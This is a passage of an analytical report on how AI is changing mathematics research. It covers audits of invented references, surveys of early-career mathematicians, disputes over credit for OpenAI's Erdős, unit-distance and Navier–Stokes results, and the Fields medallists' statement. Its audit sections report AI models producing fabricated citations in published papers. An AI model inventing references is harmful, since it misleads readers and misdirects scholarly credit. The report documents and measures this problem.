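Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is a share of references, while Topaz's one in 277 (0.36%) is a share of papers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The biomedical articles that Zhao and colleagues checked had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about one invented reference for every seven articles. Topaz's rate for 2025 works out at about one for every 320 articles. Both audits show a steep rise, but their estimates of how common invented references are differ by a factor of more than forty. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured may include real works that have become harder to match for some other reason, while Topaz's stricter test probably misses some fabrications.

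Checking references by hand is slower but more trustworthy. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started from 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. The number at the field's main conference still rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In computational linguistics, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe's *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference.

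There is no reliable estimate of the rate of invented references in mathematics papers. Zhao and colleagues include mathematics in a chart comparing fields, and find markedly higher rates in computer science and the social sciences, but they warn that their method can fail on heavily mathematical documents. Their data also end before the surge in mathematics papers. They found more invented references in papers by one author or a small team, which is concerning because single-author papers in mathematics have nearly tripled.

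A modest study could fill this gap. Mathematics papers on arXiv average about 26 references, according to Jin and colleagues, so a random sample of 500 papers would contain about 13,000 references. Librarians could check each one by hand against mathematics databases. If references were invented at the same rate as on arXiv as a whole, they would find about 50 invented references, enough for a usable estimate.

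Such a study would still reveal little about missing citations, the declaration's main complaint on credit. Invented references can also misdirect credit to researchers who already have plenty. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference names a real researcher, that person has on average 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references.

### Whether the extra papers are worse

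The editors of Organization Science, a management journal, analysed five years of submissions and reviews with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The analysis covered 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews. Submissions had risen by 42% since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the quality of the writing had fallen, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*. Manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published, in this journal or another. More than 30% of the reviews showed some AI use.

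Mathematicians should be careful with this comparison, because writing quality is a poor guide to whether a proof is correct. The link between AI scores and rejection may also arise because weaker writers use AI more often. Contaldi avoided AI detectors because their calibration is uncertain and they drift as models change, and he cites 2023 research showing that early detectors were biased against non-native English speakers. Detectors, like word counts, measure only the text, so they cannot show where a proof came from.

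The only direct comparison for mathematics suggests the opposite. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich, reports on an AI search for counterexamples to claims in arXiv papers. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had an error serious enough that a central claim needed reworking. Of 137 papers from August and September, 1.46% did, and the share with smaller, easily repaired errors fell by almost half. Only two of the later papers had serious errors, but the earlier rate would have produced about eight, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

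If the result holds up, the surge in papers has not brought a surge in detectable errors, and the new papers may even be lowering the share of wrong results. Gehrunger offers a likely reason. Many colleagues have told him that they now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. But this also weakens his test, because if authors have already removed the errors an AI checker can find, a similar checker will find fewer even if other errors have become more common. Specialists would have to read random samples from both periods to find out whether those other errors have increased.

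### What early-career mathematicians report

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a poll of graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and neighbouring fields, conducted between 17 September and 8 October 2026. The poll received 268 replies from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. It spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so its response rate is unknown. Its creators, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, call it "an informal temperature check". People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply, and almost all the replies came before OpenAI released its 722 papers.

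Of the 268 respondents, 227 named tasks for which they use AI, and most of the others use it very little. Of the 181 who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62% paid for one themselves. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. AI use may have spread quickly, since mathematicians were the least likely of the scientists covered in a February survey cited by Contaldi to use a popular AI coding agent, but the two surveys had different questions and respondents.

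None of the multiple-choice questions covered disclosure of AI use, but one written answer suggests why some respondents might not disclose it. The respondent had published a couple of papers that were "essentially write-ups of AI-discovered proofs". They thought the results were nice and good for their CV, but were not proud of them. They had also been beaten to a result by another group that used AI, and said it was hard, as usual, to tell how much AI had contributed.

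A mathematical society could measure undisclosed AI use directly by asking a random sample of authors from one month's preprints, in confidence, what they had used AI for, and comparing their answers with the statements in their papers. It would also have to follow up with those who did not reply, because authors with something to hide are the least likely to answer.

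## Three disputes over credit for AI results

Missing credit is harder for auditors to count than invented references, because it usually comes to light only when a result is famous enough for people to argue about where it came from. Mathematicians have argued publicly about three OpenAI announcements, one in October 2025 and two in 2026.

### GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems, October 2025

Thomas Bloom's website lists Erdős's problems as open or solved. In early October 2025, it listed Problem 339, a question about sums, as open. Every whole number is a sum of four squares if zero is allowed and squares can repeat, as in 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. Other sets of numbers have a similar property, with some fixed number of terms, r, in place of four. Erdős asked whether the sums of r *different* members of such a set must still make up a positive share of all whole numbers.

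Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne had answered it about twenty years earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro found their solution. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck accurately described this on X as a success in literature search. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney then ran thousands of queries and found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open, and partial results on eleven others.

Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, went much further, writing on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and Bubeck replied that the solutions had come from the literature and that searching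 it is hard.

The model correctly led people to the papers that deserved the credit. The announcement left out that credit, partly because "finding a solution" can mean either looking one up or working one out. The search helped the earlier authors, because Bloom could now list their papers. He could correct the claim quickly because it concerned his own website. A similar claim about ten results in ten different fields might have taken much longer to correct.

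### The unit distance conjecture, May 2026

The second case involved a new proof about the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

Shrinking the grid gives more pairs of points at distance 1. In a large grid with spacing 1, most points have 12 others at distance 5: four along the rows and columns, and eight that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. If the grid shrinks by a factor of 5, these distances become 1, and the number of such pairs approaches 6n.

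Some larger distances occur in even more directions. In 1946 Erdős used such grids to get about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent is slightly above 1 and falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, but he could prove only a much weaker bound. He showed that the number of pairs is at most of order n^(3/2), because two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points.

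OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. According to *Beyond the Library* (2026), the theorem is that there is a fixed number δ greater than 0, independent of n, such that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, Gowers and the leading combinatorialist Noga Alon, explained the proof in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). They attribute the result to "an internal model at OpenAI" and describe their own version as digested, somewhat simplified and somewhat more general. The construction replaces the ordinary grid with points taken from number fields, which are number systems made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. A quantity called the root discriminant normally grows as these systems get larger,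 which reduces the number of unit distances. The proof avoids this problem by using an infinite sequence of number fields whose root discriminants stay bounded. Such sequences come from work that Golod and Shafarevich published in the 1960s.

*Beyond the Library* reports a Lean formalization of 14,831 lines that assumes only two earlier results, one by Golod and Shafarevich and the other by Shafarevich alone. A separate formalization of about 33,000 lines relies on the same two. The code shows which outside theorems the proof needs, but not who first thought of using such number fields for a problem of this kind.

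Rodrigo Ochigame, who helped draft the Leiden Declaration, objected to the episode on grounds of access, attribution and method. The access objection is easy to assess because OpenAI later confirmed in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. Outsiders could check the theorem without that model, but they could not repeat the run or find out how often the model fails on comparable problems. This matters a good deal if the company presents the result as evidence of what its AI can do.

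The companion paper handles attribution well. It gives the problem's history, names the model as the discoverer and separates the discovery from the explanation, though it cannot trace what the model learned in training. The objection about method applies less to the theorem than to the company's claims about the model's ability. Those claims also depend on the prompts, the failed attempts, and how people helped choose the problem and the final answer.

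Mathematicians who admired the result mostly praised the proof itself. OpenAI published Alon's opinion that it was "an outstanding achievement" and that the model had applied sophisticated tools elegantly. Other people could also use the proof immediately. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) lists both a paper by Will Sawin that works out an explicit bound and a public discussion of the best exponent, which began the day after the announcement.

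In August, OpenAI responded to the wider criticism when it released ten more results. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, the company expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on mathematics, including the declaration's signatories, and said that attribution must be honest. A much more serious dispute began within weeks.

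### Navier–Stokes as the Clay Institute posed it

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and f is an external force such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and div u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere within a finite time. Real fluids cannot do this, so a blowup would show that the equations fail to describe them.

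In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, which lists four statements. A proof of any one of them solves the problem. In statements A and B, the external force is zero and smooth solutions always last forever, either in unlimited space (A) or in flows that repeat periodically in space (B). In statements C and D, the breakdown versions, there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no acceptable solution lasts forever. Fefferman explained that the choice gives "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

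OpenAI says it proved C and D, so its result fits the official description. C requires the force to be smooth and to fade quickly at large distances and times. OpenAI's force satisfies this because it is zero outside a bounded region and a limited period. But A and C are not exact opposites. A blowup without any force would prove C, because zero is a smooth force. A blowup that needs a force doesn't disprove A, because unforced fluids might still stay smooth forever.

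A force also lets a mathematician work backwards. She can choose a flow that blows up, put it into the equation, and define the force as whatever makes the two sides equal. But this force usually becomes infinite too. A much simpler equation, x′ = x² − x + f, shows why. Here x′ is the rate of change of x, and f is the force. If she chooses x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time t = 1, the largest terms cancel because x′ and x² both equal 1/(1 − t)². This leaves f = 1/(1 − t), which is also infinite at t = 1. If she instead chooses x = 1/(1 − t) + ½, all the infinite terms cancel and the force is the constant ¼.

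Doing this for a fluid is much harder. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren rewrote OpenAI's proof in two papers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (September 2026) constructs a swirling flow that nearly solves the equations and describes the remaining error. *Part II*, from November, adds small, rapidly oscillating pulses whose average effect cancels the main part of that error. After repeated corrections, the force is smooth and the fluid's speed still becomes infinite.

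### From Madrid to OpenAI's agents

Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the strategy of using a force to cause a blowup. Most experts studied the equations without a force and relied heavily on computer simulation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead built a solution from infinitely many smooth layers that together produce a singularity. But the forces for the layers added up to a force that was not smooth, so the result did not meet Clay's requirements.

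Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this strategy about a year before the dispute, with help from several AI models. They made the force smooth for the Euler equations, the simpler version for fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster described the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him as "the most horrendous I have ever read". Lean had confirmed the result by late August, but they wanted to make the proof readable before publishing it.

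OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company's effort began after rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The company tried a new internal model on all six that remained open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Nearly 100 AI agents first solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

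Some groups of agents worked on statements A and B, and others on C and D. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. The Navier–Stokes effort produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text), and Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

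| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Martínez-Zoroa presents new blowup techniques in his doctoral dissertation |
| By 2023 | He and Córdoba prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations, using a rough force |
| About September 2025 | Buckmaster and Alpöge take up the approach |
| 15 August 2026 | They obtain blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean |
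| 28 August | OpenAI starts training its new model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumours and launches its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI |
| 5 September | The agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes a Lean version after 17 more hours of AI work, and talks to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster publishes the pair's papers and a statement just before midnight |
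| 8 September | OpenAI announces its result, with a written proof and a Lean version |

The rumours also damaged the pair's work. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he said was "AI slop" because of pressure to publish early.

### Two accounts of the same weekend

Buckmaster and Bubeck disagree about what happened on the calls of 6 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* notes that no independent process has tested either account. The main differences are these:

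| Subject | Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI began | It sent its first prompt after information about the pair's work had reached it | It had heard only rumours, which it later connected to the pair, and saw none of their work before publication |
| Human help | OpenAI claimed "very little human input", but a whole team had worked on the problem and tried several approaches | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics |
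| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work, but thought an Anthropic employee should not author OpenAI's |
| The career remark | When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career | Bubeck was responding to a threat to publicise unfounded accusations; he apologised for his words and says he withdrew them at once |

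The two accounts agree on more than the table shows. Both describe an offer for Buckmaster to write up OpenAI's proof, and OpenAI says it also offered to let the pair publish first. Buckmaster declined. He doesn't say in his statement which paper Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from. Removing Alpöge from the Euler paper would have denied him credit for his own discovery. Leaving him off a new version of OpenAI's proof would have been an unpleasant condition, but neither he nor Buckmaster had discovered that proof.

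The disagreement about human help is partly about what counts as help. According to OpenAI's own announcement, staff chose the problems, moved agents around, gave them an earlier solution and passed ideas between groups. That is a lot of direction, even if nobody supplied a step of the argument. "Very little human input" is therefore a misleading summary of the staff's role, though it may fairly describe their contribution to the mathematics.

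Both sides also had access to AI that most mathematicians lack. Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models for the Euler proof, and that he therefore could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster says the collaboration was purely personal and that neither employer was officially involved. These statements can both be true, since an employee may use a company's tools on a project the company doesn't run.

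### Whether the pair's drafts reached the model

The most serious question concerns the drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge had put into Codex throughout their project. OpenAI staff or agents could have read them during the September effort, or the drafts could have entered OpenAI's training data, so that the new model learned from them without anyone at the company looking at them.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that no specific user data was accessed to solve the problem. Brown added that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. Buckmaster says he also asked about training and got no answer. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone.

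In its first statement on training, on 8 September, the company said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. De-identification removes names and other personal details. This protects users' privacy but does little to protect their claim to priority, because the mathematics can remain in the data without the name. If a model did learn an unpublished idea this way, de-identification would have removed the information needed to credit its author.

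The next evening OpenAI was much firmer. It told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports. That period includes the August breakthrough but leaves out most of the project's first ten months, and the statement mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's. The two statements are compatible because older data could have contributed even if the recent prompts did not.

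The type of account also matters. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. The Next Web lists what would settle the question: which products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and whether OpenAI releases its agents' logs. The logs alone would not settle it because they would not cover the model's training. No independent finding on the question had appeared by early December 2026.

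The mathematical evidence for a leak is mixed. Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of hardly anyone else trying to solve the Clay problem with a smooth force. But Fefferman's description explicitly includes that option, and OpenAI says it assigned all four statements to its agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they may well have had access to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, which could explain the similarity without any leak.

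OpenAI also points out that its Euler result has no force term, whereas the pair's does. An AI system working from their drafts might be expected to reproduce their version, so the difference is some evidence of independence, though it applies better to Euler than to the later proof. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution follows a method similar to the pair's, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. Two proofs can share a strategy and differ in most of their details, so this disagreement is unlikely to settle where the model's ideas came from.

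Nobody disputes that the rumour influenced OpenAI. Altman confirmed that the company tried the Millennium problems because it had heard that Anthropic's models had solved one. News that a problem may have been solved is valuable even without any details, because a company with millions of dollars' worth of computing can use it to decide what to work on. Ordinary citation doesn't cover this kind of influence.

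### Credit after the announcements

Credit for the individual results was easier to agree on than the history. OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force and claimed the Navier–Stokes result for itself, but said it did not intend to claim the prize. Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Fefferman called the two Spanish mathematicians the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," and said he was very happy for Buckmaster.

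In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society celebrated the achievement but said it "does not come out of a vacuum". The society traced the strategy to Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and noted that OpenAI's paper cites their work. Readers of the paper could therefore find the human sources, but the public announcement credited the Spanish researchers only after the amendment that RTVE reported. The society also objected that other researchers could not use the model.

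Experts also disagreed about how much OpenAI had solved. On the day of the announcement, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* pointed out that most specialists leave the force out when they write the problem, because they had assumed it made no difference. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that on 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force.

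The limitation depends on how smooth the force is. A function is smooth if it has derivatives of every order. It is analytic if its values near any point also follow from its derivatives at that point. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic, partly because it is zero outside a bounded region but not everywhere. An unforced fluid has a force of zero everywhere, which is analytic, so a theorem that excludes this sort of blowup for analytic forces also excludes it for unforced fluids. Other kinds of blowup remain possible.

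Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that the Clay problem is settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". Córdoba defends the use of a force because every fluid we know of is subject to one, such as gravity. He has a point, but the force in this proof is precisely designed and doesn't resemble gravity. It is accurate to say that OpenAI solved the Clay problem, but not that it showed an undisturbed fluid can blow up. A headline that leaves out the force overstates the AI's result and hides the part of the idea that came from Madrid.

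Lei and Ren call OpenAI's work a major advance and describe their own papers as a readable account with no original mathematical contribution, even though they introduced a new model to explain one part of the construction. Gowers would give such explainers most of the credit, but the prize rules and the headlines leave them out.

### How the declaration's practices apply

Case reports like these show that credit can go wrong and at which step, but not how often. All three concern famous problems and the same company, and people with access to journalists or a large online audience were able to object. An unknown mathematician whose lemma appears uncited in a minor AI-assisted paper has no such audience and may never notice. The sample could also overstate the problem, because hardly anyone writes about an announcement that cites everybody correctly.

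The Leiden Declaration came too late for the first two cases, but its practices would have helped in all three, though not equally. Proper attribution would have prevented almost all of the Erdős episode, since Weil needed only to list the ten sets of earlier authors, whose papers his colleagues already had. The companion paper to the unit distance result already followed much of the declaration's guidance on credit. A full record of the run would have explained the method, but outsiders could have tested it only with access to the model.

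Disclosure would also have helped in the Navier–Stokes dispute, especially if OpenAI had described its staff's part accurately from the start and released the prompts and logs with the proof. But the declaration's proposal on consent to AI training concerns authors' material and publishing agreements, and doesn't clearly cover an unpublished draft that a mathematician types into a commercial tool under the product's terms. After the dispute, OpenAI made further commitments and 25 Fields medallists issued a statement, but neither could establish what the model had already learned.

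Mathematicians can partly protect their priority before they publish. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean proof on 22 August and could have posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that day. A fingerprint is a short code that doesn't reveal the file's contents but can later prove that the file existed. Posting it would have given them public evidence of their proof, dated ten days before OpenAI started, and more time to write a readable paper. It would not have stopped a company from learning from their drafts.

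## Whether AI is biasing what mathematicians study and reward

OpenAI turned to the Navier–Stokes equations because of a rumour, and within weeks specialists were writing papers to explain its result or identify its limits, so a company had set part of their agenda. The Leiden Declaration warns that this could become common. Its warning contains three claims that need different evidence. First, mathematicians may choose questions because AI can handle them, regardless of how important experts think they are. Second, universities, funders and prize committees may start to favour people who use AI. Third, researchers who cannot get the best tools, or who refuse on principle to use them, may fall behind.

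Any of these could be true without the others. For example, even if every department hired only heavy AI users, those people might still work on the deepest questions. So far the evidence consists mostly of the observations and fears of well-known mathematicians, along with the record of which problems AI systems have worked on.

### The problems that companies chose

AI companies' best-known mathematical results of the past year came from these problems:

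| Date | Company and result | Where the problem came from |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind, 13 useful answers to Erdős problems | Its agent tried all 700 problems listed as open on one website |
| Early 2026 | Math Inc., a formal proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions | Volunteers were already formalizing this theorem |
| May | OpenAI, the unit distance conjecture | Erdős's conjecture of 1946, tried while staff evaluated a new model |
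| August | OpenAI, ten results in mathematics and computer science | They included open problems that specialists considered major |
| September | Anthropic, a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Kevin Buzzard's team was already formalizing it |
| September | OpenAI, the Navier–Stokes problem | The Clay Institute's list of million-dollar problems |
| October | OpenAI, 722 papers | Its model attempted about 4,000 open problems |
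| November | An Anthropic mathematician with Claude, the Riemann hypothesis | The Clay Institute's list |
| December | Anthropic, the invariant subspace problem | A question that mathematicians had asked for decades |

Mathematicians had called most of the famous problems here important before any company worked on them. This supports Gowers's argument in July that if a company produced a lot of research that mathematicians found dull, its money could not persuade them to change their minds. Instead, he sees mathematicians remarking that a result does X but not Y, and companies taking this as a challenge to do Y.

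He is probably right about persuasion. But companies also choose among the problems that mathematicians value, and so far they have mostly chosen ones with short statements, definite answers and famous names. None of these results is a new theory or a better definition, which many mathematicians value just as highly but which would be much harder to announce. In June, Michael Harris offered a commercial explanation, telling the news agency AFP that the main AI companies were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). Harris helped write the declaration and is hardly neutral, but the timing fits his explanation, since Anthropic and the owner of xAI had both just moved towards stock market listings.

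Even a company with no preference among fields would skew the literature if its model solved problems in some fields more often than in others. OpenAI published papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model attempted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attempts were split evenly between two equally important fields, and that the model solved 16% of the problems in the first and 2% in the second. OpenAI would then publish 320 solutions in the first field and 40 in the second. A student looking for a thesis topic would see the solutions but not the failures. OpenAI could show how large this effect is by publishing the full list of attempts with their fields.

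### What sort of mathematics AI does well

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) tried to work out which problems suit language models. Writing a few days after OpenAI announced its ten August results, he observed that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved were problems of finding an example or a counterexample. These included the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain polynomial maps have inverses.

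One of the ten August results shows what finding an example can involve. The problem concerns a set of points, with a line joining every pair, and asks how many points there can be if the lines are coloured so that no three points form a triangle of a single colour. Two colours are enough for five points, if the sides of a pentagon get one colour and its diagonals the other, but not for six. Each of the five points can be replaced with a copy of the whole figure, with two new colours used inside the copies. Four colours are then enough for 25 points, and repeating the step shows that six are enough for 125, so the maximum number of points grows at least exponentially with the number of colours. OpenAI's model proved that it grows faster than exponentially, which meant showing that much better colourings exist. Gowers had once worked on the problem and had not necessarily expected to see it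 solved in his lifetime.

He doubts, however, that AI is especially good at statements of the form "there exists". Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this is also a statement that there exists a threshold beyond which the claim holds, but nobody would call the threshold an example.

Gowers thinks the more likely explanation is how models search. They can draw on an enormous amount of mathematics and work fast, so they can make many failed attempts. This suits methods such as trying out standard examples, picking an object at random, or building one in stages so that it meets one easy condition after another. It is less suited to methods that depend on judging whether an approach is making progress. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, its responses often described reducing the question to a narrower one. This sounded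 promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so a model can't easily learn this kind of judgment from its training text.

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts the year's results similarly, into counterexamples and known techniques applied in ways experts had missed. Later results fit the pattern only partly. OpenAI's fluid and Claude's operator are both constructions, but the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about every one of a function's infinitely many zeros. Gowers had expected his description to become outdated quickly.

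If AI is better at some kinds of mathematics than others, people might crowd into the areas where it helps most, as the Leiden Declaration predicts, or leave them because a machine could finish first. Sang-il Oum, who leads the discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, has seen some crowding. He told the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that people without mathematical training were writing a growing number of papers in which a language model found a counterexample to some small problem, often without understanding the content. He also fears that running a model on masses of problems and reporting the few it solves will stop new growth in the field.

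The arXiv disclosure data do not establish which response is more common. They show in which fields authors acknowledge AI help most often, but not whether anyone changed fields to use it. A better study would follow individual authors and new doctoral students and check whether more of them entered heavily AI-assisted fields after late 2025 than before.

### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a statement calling the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians "severely misaligned". Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, reproduces the text and says it came out of a week's discussion among the signatories. He regrets that they had no time to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had done.

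Their main argument is that solving a famous problem is no longer a good test of understanding. It used to be one because people could usually solve such a problem only by finding new ideas, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Solving problems was therefore "a tool and proxy" for insight. An AI system can produce the solution without the rest of this process, much as a cyclist can post a fast time on a running course without being a good runner. Companies that treat solved problems as a benchmark are then pursuing the proxy and may damage the insight it stood for.

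The medallists go further and warn that mass-producing such answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground" in which new ideas might have grown. Mathematicians often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. Ideas conceived by AI also need people willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. If machines solve the training problems first, and fewer people then want to absorb the results, mathematics will lose students and ideas will go undeveloped.

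In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes learning from a problem he failed to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37, which differ by 12 and 18, which differ by 6. He found that repeated differences of nth powers always end in the constant n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), a rule that a child could get from a chatbot in seconds. He never proved the theorem, but because of this work he later understood polynomials much better than he would have otherwise.

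One childhood memory can't show that the wider damage has begun. The medallists offer no data either, and their "could" makes the claim a forecast. Alessio Figalli, one of the 25, emphasised education instead in an interview headlined *No AI will replace mathematicians, but I am concerned about education* (ETH Zurich, 2026).

Terence Tao's signature drew particular attention because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI in late May. By September he was calling the video "that infamous advertisement". Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, quotes him as writing that companies were increasingly absorbed in a race to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society". His earlier optimism makes his criticism more persuasive than a lifelong critic's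 would be. However, he seems to object to the companies' direction, and the statement he signed still says that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine understanding.

In the same week, a group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun preparing before the Navier–Stokes news. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an early signatory of the medallists' statement, told Howlett that the current relationship between mathematics and AI companies was "both harmful and short-sighted".

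### Replies to the medallists

Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and says he worries that the community could become bitterly divided. He did not sign the declaration because he rejects the view that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, others solve problems mainly to gain understanding, and many fall in between. He does not want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament is wrong.

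If mathematicians legitimately disagree about what the subject is for, it is harder to argue that AI distorts mathematics, because there is no single undistorted agenda against which to measure a bias. Mathematicians could still object that a company is shifting the balance between their views without asking them.

More than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' statement by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the two responses, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU Munich, found it unsurprising that corporations have commercial goals. He agreed that mathematics is about understanding, but pointed out that departments count papers and citations, journals compete for results, and committees judge postdocs by their publication lists. He argued that the profession had rewarded output for decades and could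 hardly blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to press for different rewards.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He pointed to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge with large rewards, which satellite navigation now does without requiring expertise. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, he argued, that is a discovery in itself and not a loss. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because sailors needed their longitude and did not much care how anyone found it, whereas the medallists say that most of a famous problem's value lay in how people solved it.

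Gans (2026), an economist, offers a better comparison in *The Mathematicians are struggling*. He remembers going to a university library for one book and finding a more useful one beside it on the shelf. Few readers would give up online search to get the shelves back, but they did lose a way of finding books they weren't looking for. The medallists describe a similar loss in mathematics, where such incidental discoveries were often the main value of the work.

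### Hiring, funding and recognition

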